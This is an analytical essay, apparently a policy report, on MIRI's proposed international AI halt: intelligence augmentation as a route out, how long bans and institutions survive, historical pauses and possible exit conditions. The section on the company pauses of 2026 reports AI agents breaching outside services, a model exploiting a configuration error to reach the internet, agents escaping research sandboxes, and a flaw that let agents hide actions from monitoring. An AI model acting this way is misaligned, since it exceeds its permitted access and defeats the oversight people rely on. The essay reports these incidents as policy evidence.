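A gain of 7 IQ points would make little difference to one child, but it would matter more across a large population. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 30 people in a million score above 160. If the average rose by 7 points, about 200 would. A country that used embryo selection on a large scale could have several times as many exceptional scientists in the next generation. Most would be like today's best scientists, though, and MIRI thinks those scientists are not good enough.

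### Repeated selection in cell culture

Choosing from more embryos soon stops helping much. The best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, only about twice as far as the best of ten. Repeated selection could go much further, because each round would start with the embryos chosen in the previous one.

In iterated embryo selection, technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. This would compress several human generations into a laboratory project. Benson-Tilsen also describes iterated meiotic selection, a version that uses cultured cells. Technicians would induce meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and passes on half of them. They would sequence the resulting cells, fuse the best ones and repeat, making an embryo only at the end. Alternatively, technicians could pick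 the best individual chromosomes from different cells and assemble them in one cell.

Benson-Tilsen calculates that iterated meiotic selection could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. He assumes that the score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so he divides by three and gets a gain of about 50 IQ points. The 12 per cent figure is for unrelated people. With the within-family correlations used above, the gain would be about 35 points for the public score and 67 for the commercial one.

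All these figures assume that the effects of individual variants continue to add up far outside the normal range. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, points out that there is very little data on people at the extremes, however many volunteers researchers recruit. A combination of variants that nobody has ever had might produce a smaller gain than predicted, or harm the child.

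The technique doesn't exist yet. Beren reported in November 2025 that scientists had made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice, but not yet in humans. Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. An egg or sperm needs the right marks for an embryo to develop normally, and nobody fully knows how to restore them in cultured cells. He considers knowing which variants to select a much smaller obstacle.

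### Germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so that the child inherits the change in every cell. It would let editors combine favourable variants directly instead of relying on chance. Some advocates estimate that giving an embryo all the favourable variants already known could add about 30 IQ points.

Doctors can sometimes correct a disease with a single edit, but no known variant adds many IQ points, so raising intelligence would take a very large number of edits. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of working without damage, only about 37 per cent of embryos would come through 100 edits unharmed. Beren considers reliability and editing at many sites major unsolved problems, and expects laboratories to combine editing with selection to discard damaged embryos.

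Gene editing also requires knowing which variants cause the difference in ability. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant can predict IQ only because it lies near another that affects IQ. Embryo selection still works in that case because the embryo inherits both variants, but editing the wrong one would have no effect on IQ.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment showed that edited embryos could become children, but it involved only one gene and had nothing to do with intelligence.

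Scientists could instead try to edit the brain cells of adults. Adults can consent and would not need 20 years to grow up. But getting the editing molecules into enough brain cells is difficult, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A gain of that size in leading researchers could be more useful during a halt than a much larger gain in babies.

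### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons or send signals to them. Existing implants let paralysed people type or move a cursor, which restores an ability most people already have. Yudkowsky and Soares note that screens already deliver information to the brain very efficiently. To make someone more capable, an implant would have to connect with thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain represents them.

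Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can learn to use new connections without a programmer telling them how. Long-range wiring makes up half of the human brain, compared with about a tenth of the rodent brain, so faster links between distant regions might improve thinking. He guesses that a large effect would need more than a million connections. In 2024, implants provided fewer than 10,000, and electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded from.

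Linking two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many connections. Benson-Tilsen thinks that alone makes it worth trying, though he isn't sure it would make the pair much better at philosophical problems than talking would.

### Whole-brain emulation

To emulate a brain, scientists would scan it in enough detail to simulate its neurons on a computer. If the emulation worked, it would be a digital person who could think faster than a biological one. Researchers could copy it, inspect it and test changes to it. It would not have to grow up, and the size of a skull would not limit it.

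Benson-Tilsen considers brain emulation harder and riskier than the biological methods, because scientists would have to build a working mind instead of modifying one that already works. Neuroscientists understand some of what neurons do in less than a second, but much less about the slower changes that thinking depends on. A comment on Benson-Tilsen's survey cites the prediction market Manifold, which gave emulation a 48 per cent chance by 2039. A reply gives good reason to discount that forecast, since traders have little incentive to tie up money for so long.

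Emulation also weakens the claim that augmented people would be safe because they are human. The deeper parts of the brain, which do much to shape people's values, vary more in physiology than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take more work. If engineers filled the gaps with whatever seemed to work, they might create a clever mind with distorted values. Even a faithful copy of a kind person might change after the equivalent of thousands of years of thought. Supporters suggest emulating many people and enhancing them slowly, so that none gains too much power. Whoever owned the computers would also control the emulations.

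The same research could advance AI, because a partly successful emulation might reveal how the brain learns, and engineers could build machines that learn the same way. Beren thinks this leaves a narrow range of futures in which neuroscience is good enough to help align enhanced people but not good enough to produce AI directly. Under the draft agreement, restrictions could extend to other kinds of AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The Executive Council might therefore have to stop emulation projects that some of its members were counting on to end the halt.

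### Would a halt last long enough?

If a halt began in 2027 and parents started using embryo selection at once, the first children would be ready for research between about 2048 and 2058. For the stronger genetic methods, Beren expects 15 to 30 years of biotechnology research before anyone could use them widely. The children would then need another 20 to 30 years to grow up and train, so they would be ready between 2062 and 2087. Beren himself estimates 40 to 50 years in total, because he allows only 20 for growing up. These estimates don't include the time the new researchers would then need to solve alignment.

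Some of this could go faster. Beren imagines a programme that produces millions of enhanced people a year, which would need artificial wombs. Producing a few thousand researchers would not, and it could begin before regulators had approved the methods for general use. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems designed only for biotechnology might speed up the work, and the draft agreement would probably allow many of them. But childhood can't be shortened much. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for augmentation projects, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that reproductive methods are harder to improve by trial and error than engineering ones. If laboratories had to see how one group of children turned out before improving the method, each attempt would take about 20 years.

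A halt might well not last that long. If it had a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 25 years and a 40 per cent chance of lasting 45. At 5 per cent a year, those chances would fall to 28 and 10 per cent. The United States would hold 11 presidential elections in 45 years, and any of the winners could give 12 months' notice of withdrawal. These rates are only illustrative, but a plan that needs 45 years of continuous cooperation between two rivals is much more fragile than one that needs ten.

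Even if the halt held for 45 years, about two-thirds of the people alive at its start would have died by then, at the death rate Bostrom uses.

*New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that shortening a 40- to 50-year programme by ten years would still reduce existential risk meaningfully. A reader replied that general AI might arrive within 15 years, and that it would make more sense to align it directly and then use it to enhance people. That objection is strong if AI development continues, but it matters less during a halt, when each year saved makes it more likely that the enhanced researchers would be ready before the agreement failed. If the agreement had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, cutting the wait from 45 years to 35 would raise the chance that it lasts long enough from 40 per cent to 49 per cent.

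Some critics who prefer controlled AI development to MIRI's halt also see augmentation as a fallback if alignment proves too hard. MIRI would forbid that development, so its plan depends more on augmentation succeeding than theirs does.

### Would abler people be wiser or safer?

Intelligent people can be selfish and can use their intelligence to defend bad ideas. Beren argues that humans are already the worst case of the alignment problem. They want power and status, some are accomplished liars, and great power tends to corrupt them. Engineers can copy an AI system, return it to an earlier state and inspect at least some of its reasoning, but they can do none of this with a person. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so one person's good character would be little evidence of another's. Beren concludes that if people can't align AI systems they designed themselves, they have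 no hope of aligning a new kind of human.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have ordinary human brains and emotions. These people would not need to become superintelligent, only able enough to design a superintelligence properly. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives. They accept that it is reasonable to worry about the group seizing power.

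Beren and MIRI are partly talking about different plans. Beren has in mind millions of people with IQs of perhaps 300 taking over the economy, whereas MIRI wants a much smaller group of researchers. His argument is strong against the larger plan. The smaller one is closer to ordinary experience, since societies already contain people of very unequal ability and mostly survive. But an IQ of 205 is outside that experience too, and MIRI can't reasonably treat a small group as harmless while expecting it to solve a problem no one else has solved.

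Beren also argues that people learn most of their moral values from their culture, and infers that an AI could too. Enhanced children could learn values the same way, so they compare better with AI than he suggests. They would also grow up slowly enough for others to notice some problems.

Enhanced people might also not want to work on alignment. Selecting embryos for predicted intelligence doesn't determine what careers the children will choose. Some might prefer physics or music, and others might want to build more capable AI, which they would be very good at if the halt collapsed. Children who learned that adults had created them to save the world might resent it, and forcing them to do the work would be wrong and a poor way to get honest judgments.

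Benson-Tilsen asks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) whether augmentation would raise or lower the risk of extinction from AI. He expects it to lower the risk, but invites counterarguments and says he could still talk himself out of the work. In the second part, he sets out the case against his own view, including the possibility that raising intelligence would make some other trait worse.

### Unequal access and the law

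Wealthy parents would probably get access first. Beren puts the cost of one enhanced child at roughly $100,000, about the price of IVF and surrogacy. Polygenic scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, who were mostly of European descent. Selection could therefore add a biological advantage to existing inequalities of wealth and race. Governments could pay for treatment and collect data from more varied populations, but the data collection would take time.

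Unequal augmentation between countries could threaten the halt. If China had 1,000 exceptional researchers and the United States had none, American leaders might suspect that China was preparing to leave the agreement and win the race. A joint programme would reduce that suspicion, but the two governments would have to agree on how to produce and educate children.

The law is a serious obstacle to editing. Britain and many other countries forbid doctors to implant an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has for years barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of this. Embryo selection faces fewer legal barriers there. A government could repeal its ban, and a small programme would need only one willing country, but experiments on children who can't consent would remain controversial. Benson-Tilsen replies that selection could also make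 the children unusually healthy, and the prospect of preventing disease gives supporters a reason unrelated to AI to develop the technology. But a halt needs broad public support, and its advocates could lose some by promising a generation of genetically enhanced scientists.

### Why augmentation is not an exit condition

Soares has proposed augmentation partly because regulators might struggle to decide when it was safe to resume AI development, whereas an enhancement programme has much clearer goals and would be easier to judge. A government could indeed count the enhanced researchers and measure how well they solve difficult problems, but it would still not know whether they had solved alignment.

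Suppose 100 enhanced researchers told the Executive Council that they could build a safe superintelligence. The Council's members probably wouldn't understand the full argument. Asking other enhanced researchers to check it would help only if they didn't all make the same mistake. Those who had spent their careers on the project might also badly want the superintelligence to be built. If 90 approved and ten objected, someone of ordinary ability would have to decide whom to believe.

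The Council could prepare for that decision by testing the researchers' judgment in other fields. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who succeed whenever they expect to, and anyone can check such a record. The researchers could predict the results of difficult experiments or say which of their proposed proofs would survive a computer check. If they were right in 300 cases out of 300, the Council could be 95 per cent confident that their error rate was below about 1 per cent on problems of that kind. It would still have to decide whether alignment was such a problem and whether a 1 per cent chance of extinction was acceptable. The researchers could advise on the first question but would have no special authority on the second, since everyone else would share the risk.

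Augmentation would be even less suitable as a formal requirement. If the treaty required enhanced researchers to approve ending the halt, a country that objected to genetic enhancement could prolong the halt by blocking the programme. Ordinary researchers might also solve alignment first, and the world would then have to wait for enhanced children to grow up and confirm the solution.

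## Do temporary bans and international bodies outlast their purpose?

Some temporary bans have outlasted the reason for them, but the best-known pauses in scientific research ended within about three years. The ban on commercial whaling has lasted four decades, although the governments that adopted it promised to reconsider it by 1990. International organisations tend to last longer than research pauses, yet nearly four in ten of the organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 no longer exist. A halt could therefore fail early or go on too long.

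### How a halt could become entrenched

A rule or institution is entrenched when it persists after the reason for it has weakened or gone. The draft agreement has no end date, so the halt could become entrenched because people followed ordinary incentives, even if nobody planned it.

The CTB would need a large budget to employ inspectors, chip trackers and model testers. Officials who finish a task tend to look for another one instead of closing their office. In a halt, the same officials would supply much of the evidence about whether it was safe to resume. Even honest officials could be biased, since people who have spent 20 years looking for dangers will probably find the next one convincing. Governments could reduce this problem by keeping the off switch after the halt. Supervised development might need as many inspectors as a ban, so the staff could recommend ending the halt without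 abolishing their own jobs.

Companies and governments would adapt to the halt. A company that owned the best model when the halt began would face no competitor with a better model until the halt ended. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that international institutions are easier to maintain than to build, so governments often keep mediocre ones. An American president who had come to doubt the need for the halt might still hesitate to give up inspections in China that had taken ten years to negotiate.

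Because the United States and China each have a veto, either could keep the halt going by hesitating. If each government were willing to end it in half of all years, and their views were unrelated, both would be willing in only a quarter of years.

During a long halt, the people best able to argue for resuming development would leave the field. Member states could not fund or teach banned research, so after 20 years few people under 45 would ever have trained a frontier model. The companies that lobby for AI development today would have closed or found other business. The loss of expertise would also make resuming more dangerous, which would give officials a good reason to delay further.

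Officials' fear of being blamed for a disaster could also prolong the halt. Suppose that, counting everyone's gains and losses, it would be right to resume development once the risk of disaster fell to 10 per cent. That implies the disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good. An official who felt the full weight of the disaster but only a tenth of the benefit would wait until the risk was about 1.1 per cent. If research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting for this lower risk would add about 21 years to the halt. MIRI considers a 10 per cent risk unacceptable, so it might welcome the official's bias.

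### What would push governments to end it early

The most obvious pressure to end a halt would be financial. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Investors would feel those costs immediately, but no one would see the catastrophe that the halt prevented.

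New leaders might also care less about the agreement than those who signed it. A president who had campaigned against the halt could withdraw without admitting a mistake.

Rivalry has already ended one moratorium between superpowers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they had no inspectors and no binding agreement. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it did not do so. The Soviet Union began testing again on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Neither had to show that testing had become safe or that the moratorium was no longer needed. MIRI's draft would provide inspectors and a notice period. Similar terms might have made the Soviet decision harder to hide and slower to carry out.

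These pressures would probably be strongest in the first years, when the AI companies still had their staff and investors still hoped to recover their money. Entrenchment would take longer. A halt might therefore be fragile at first and hard to end later, and international organisations show a similar pattern.

### How long international organisations survive

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. The 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within 20 years. About a fifth of all the organisations therefore ended in their first two decades, or roughly 1 per cent a year. At that rate, an organisation would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 45 years, which is how long the world might have to wait for researchers with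 strongly augmented intelligence.

Members usually ended these organisations deliberately. They formally dissolved 58, replaced 61 with successors and merged 40 into other bodies, while 48 became inactive. Only four reached an expiry date set in their founding treaty, mainly because most organisations never had such a date.

Security organisations died most often and technical ones least often. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, both survived two world wars. Global organisations also outlasted regional ones. The CTB would do technical work for a global membership, but its purpose would be security, which would probably divide members much more than postal services do. Organisations were especially likely to die during wars and other upheavals. About a quarter of existing organisations died in the 1930s and a slightly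 larger share in the 1940s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

The risk of death was highest in an organisation's first three decades and then declined. This fits the idea that institutions become entrenched with age, but a simpler explanation is that some organisations are fragile from the start and die first. The survivors would then look sturdier even if none of them had changed.

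*The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and finds that members dissolve them at a much lower rate than minor ones. A body that policed the world's AI chips would be a major one.

None of these figures measures how often an organisation outlived its purpose. A body counts as dead whether it closed because it had finished its work or because its members went to war. An organisation can also survive after members have lifted its main restriction, or disappear while the restriction continues under another treaty. The figures are therefore better evidence about whether a halt's institutions would last than about whether an authorised exit would work.

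*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) comes closer to measuring whether organisations still serve their purpose. Gray studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 that aimed to promote free trade among their members. For each year, she compared the members' actual trade with what a standard model predicted from their wealth, distance and common ties such as language. She classed an active organisation as a "zombie" if its members traded less than predicted. About 52 per cent were alive and functioning, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. These percentages appear to count each organisation once for every year.

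Low trade isn't always a secretariat's fault, so the count of zombie organisations is rough. But her examples show how far an organisation can drift from its purpose. The Arab Maghreb Union went 18 years without a full meeting. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade and moved into peacekeeping, where it did much better.

Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. Organisations do better when they can attract able people and let them carry out policy without constant political interference. She describes a Caribbean trade body, CARICOM, that struggled to fill senior posts at its headquarters in Guyana as the city around it grew poorer and more violent. If the CTB lost its best people, it might keep meeting and publishing reports after it had stopped finding hidden chips, which would make the halt easier to evade. It would also be worse at judging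 a safety case, which would make the halt harder to end properly.

In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests watching for this by comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. She adds a fourth category, change, for organisations that are turning into something else. Governments could apply the same check to a halt, although a CTB could remain active while working on the wrong things.

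Withdrawals can also end an organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of this rises with the share of members that leave. Organisations tend to survive the departure of a regional hegemon, however, and many hegemons return, often after reforms. An organisation overseeing a halt could survive an American withdrawal, but the halt itself would have failed if American companies were training larger models.

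### How long governments intend treaties to last

Treaties of unlimited duration are less common than the famous ones suggest. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) draws on 234 agreements chosen at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most of them had a fixed term. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on treaty design, puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. About 70 per cent of the sample also let members withdraw.

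Koremenos argues that governments choose fixed terms when they can't predict how an agreement will affect them. A country may refuse a permanent commitment but accept a short one that it can renegotiate after seeing the results. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that fixed terms are more common where uncertainty is high. By that reasoning, a treaty about superintelligence is an obvious candidate for a fixed term.

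A fixed term is less useful if governments learn little before it ends. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) presents a mathematical model in which members gradually discover who gains from an agreement and then renegotiate. In the model, members gain less from renegotiating when more random events obscure the agreement's effects. During a halt, governments would soon learn what they were giving up and whether other members were cheating. They would learn much less about whether anyone could build a safe superintelligence, because the halt would forbid attempts to build one.

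Koremenos gives coffee as an example of a series of temporary agreements that lasted as long as members needed them. A 1962 agreement limited each country's exports to raise and stabilise prices. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. In her account, the cartel was no longer needed once Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War had ended. But the ending was less orderly than this suggests. Members suspended the quotas in 1989 because they couldn't agree on new ones, and coffee prices fell sharply, which shows that governments can agree several times to renew a treaty and still fail the next time.

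### Research pauses that ended

In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. The voluntary pause was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the bacteria from spreading.

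About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to end the seven-month pause for most experiments if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. For the riskier work, they recommended secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over several years as the risks turned out to be smaller than many had feared. In one set of experiments, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus was.

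The people who decided to resume largely wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they knew the subject but had an obvious interest in the outcome. Some outsiders were unconvinced. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the ban for another three. It allowed the work in early 1977, after a panel of citizens recommended extra safeguards.

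The pause ended cleanly, but the NIH committee that Berg's group had requested lasted much longer. It later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy, and the NIH did not rename it and broaden its role until 2019.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made bird flu more transmissible between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and for governments to review the rules. They kept the pause in place for a year, about six times as long as planned.

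The US government then imposed a broader pause in October 2014. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for such work. Officials commissioned a risk assessment and took advice from a biosecurity board. The health department published a review procedure on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

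This condition only required the government to write a document, which it did without settling the scientific dispute. Critics still thought some of the experiments were too dangerous at any level of supervision. Before the pause ended, the NIH had let ten of the 21 affected projects continue, which gives some support to those who expect a council to permit useful research during a halt. The 2017 exit was authorised, but a new government reversed it in May 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research again until officials wrote another policy.

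### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It committed to keep the ban under review using the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. This is one of the closest precedents for MIRI's proposal, because scientists were supposed to supply the evidence and governments would then decide.

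The scientists did much of what the Commission had asked. They assessed several stocks and found that some, including minke whales, were abundant. They also designed a cautious formula for setting catch limits and tested it in computer simulations, including cases where the population estimates were wrong. The Commission declined to adopt the formula in 1993, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the formula a year later but refused to use it until members agreed on a system for inspecting whaling ships. Talks about inspection broke down in 2006.

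Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so a little over a quarter of the members can keep the whaling ban in place. Many of them came to oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were. For them, the ban has not outlasted its purpose, which is now to protect whales from hunting. Some populations also remain far below their original size. But for members who had accepted the ban as a temporary measure to rebuild stocks, the condition for ending it changed after they agreed to it.

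Those members found other ways around the ban. Norway had formally objected to it, so it was not legally bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to hunt. Japan proposed in 2018 that the Commission permit some commercial whaling, lost the vote 41 to 27, and left the following year. The ban is still in force, but it does not stop three of the countries most interested in whaling from hunting commercially.

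A halt could also outlast its purpose if leaders wanted to deal with unemployment or concentrated power before lifting it. Either problem could delay the end of the halt, as ship inspection did for the whaling ban. The whaling ban survived Japan's departure because a few hunters could not wipe out the recovery of whales elsewhere, but a halt could not withstand China's departure in the same way.

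### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Several countries without nuclear weapons had resisted a permanent commitment because they did not know whether it would hold back their civil nuclear industries, or whether the nuclear powers would disarm as promised. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* treats the limited term as a way to cope with this kind of uncertainty.

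In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East. But they gave up the chance to threaten to refuse a later extension.

The NPT had not outlasted its purpose when its fixed term ended, because the danger of nuclear proliferation remained. But its history shows that a fixed term can become permanent if the rules for the decision at the end allow it. The negotiators of 1968 did not include immediate termination among the options, and extension required only a majority vote, which made it fairly easy. If each extension had required unanimity, one determined opponent might have ended the treaty.

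### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have also paused their own work, but resumed it much sooner than most scientists or governments did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into four other services. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and expand monitoring.

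OpenAI's pause on its largest planned run, meant to allow time to gather more evidence of alignment, did not become entrenched. The run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had set the condition, gathered the evidence and judged that there was enough of it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at a briefing ten days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere. OpenAI also complained that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

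OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company repaired these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to monitor agents and shut them down.

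OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of the company's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The repairs may have been good, but OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to confirm that before it restarted training.

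Anthropic took similar steps that summer after its models breached three outside organisations during tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. But a company can remove its own conditions for a larger pause before they ever apply. Until February of that year, Anthropic had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then dropped that promise, and under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

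### What the clean endings had in common

| Restriction | Who could end it | Stated condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Each government | None binding, while treaty talks continued | The Soviet Union resumed, then the United States |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The scientists observing it | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Resumed under safety rules after seven months |
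| Commercial whaling, since 1985–86 | Three-quarters of votes cast | Scientific review and an assessment by 1990 | Still in force, though three whaling countries avoid it |
| NPT, first 25 years | A majority of members | A conference after 25 years | Extended indefinitely |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012–13 | The researchers | 60 days for discussion | Resumed after a year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | The US government | A new federal policy | Resumed under a review procedure after 38 months |
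| OpenAI's largest run, August 2026 | OpenAI | More evidence of alignment | Restarted ten days after OpenAI announced the hold |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards | Resumed after 11 days |

The bans that ended cleanly were ones that a single institution, or a small group with a common interest, could lift alone. Most of these decision-makers also wanted the work to resume. Their conditions for lifting the bans were usually tasks they could complete, such as writing a policy or repairing a computer system. Work generally resumed under new precautions, so they didn't have to prove the danger had disappeared.

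The whaling ban lasted because a minority could block any change and because enough members had come to value the ban for itself. The promised assessment obliged the Commission to consider new limits but not to adopt any. MIRI's Executive Council would be small, like the groups that ended their pauses quickly, but its two members would be rivals and either could block a decision. The whaling scientists could count whales, but the Council would have to judge a scientific condition that nobody knows how to measure.

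These cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and the pauses that ended quickly combined a single decision-maker, an easy condition and people eager to resume. The sample is also biased, because people remember famous successes and notorious failures better than the many restrictions that ended quietly. Even in an unbiased sample, five clean endings out of five for pauses controlled by the people who imposed them would be compatible with a true success rate of only about 55 per cent.

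Ending a halt quickly also isn't necessarily wise. The recombinant-DNA scientists could begin with weakened bacteria, and they might well have been able to contain the damage if they had misjudged the risk. OpenAI restarted training in August after one security failure and had to stop again in September after another. It could learn from the second failure because the model had gained only limited internet access and people could still shut it down.

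## What exit rules have others proposed, and should a halt expire unless renewed?

Most people who have proposed a halt are no more precise than MIRI about what would end it. The fullest treatment is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper by Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for resuming development. The agreement would lapse if its members could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. That is risky when the purpose is to prevent human extinction, because one government could end the halt by refusing to renew it. An open-ended ban on superintelligence, with individual restrictions that expire, would probably be better.

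### What Finke found in earlier treaties

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a limit on training compute like MIRI's, while some weaker AI powers have not. He also assumes that the participating countries can't switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He expects the limit to rise in steps and calls anything that permits an increase a "relaxation condition".

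He looked for such conditions in treaties on nuclear arms, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them says that the treaty ends once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses deal with members that want to leave, or with what happens when the term runs out. New START, for example, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for ten years, with an optional extension of up to five. The two countries extended it, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, although nuclear weapons are as dangerous as ever.

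Finke modeled the structure of his proposal on the ozone treaties. Governments committed to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 without accepting binding cuts in emissions, then agreed on cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, he would impose the restrictions at the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

Under the general law of treaties, members can end a treaty at any time if they all consent, even if it has no exit clause. A member can also try to leave because of a fundamental change in circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. That argument would be hard to win, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and anyone negotiating a halt would foresee this one.

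### How he judges the possible conditions

Finke looks for four properties in a relaxation condition, in order of importance: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition holds only when people have dealt adequately with the risks of advanced AI, even if companies spend heavily to satisfy it and other groups spend heavily to keep the halt in place. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves governments a plausible way out if they change their minds about AI. Members should also be able to verify the condition, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. Finke's ranking is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He expects less worried governments to care relatively more about the last three properties.

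| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
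| Conditions written later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgments. His medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause more. Finke also points out that a few uneventful years with restricted systems would be weak evidence that unrestricted ones were safe.

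He gives only preparedness a high grade for accuracy. Preparedness here means safety research together with society's ability to cope with advanced AI, and he sketches several ways to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might disagree with the council about how much risk to accept, or about how much weight to give unemployment. The council could instead judge solutions to a published list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problems might include building AI systems with a mathematical proof that they meet certain safety requirements, or building a capable model whose outputs people could explain completely. Each government might also have to file a plan for dealing with mass job losses.

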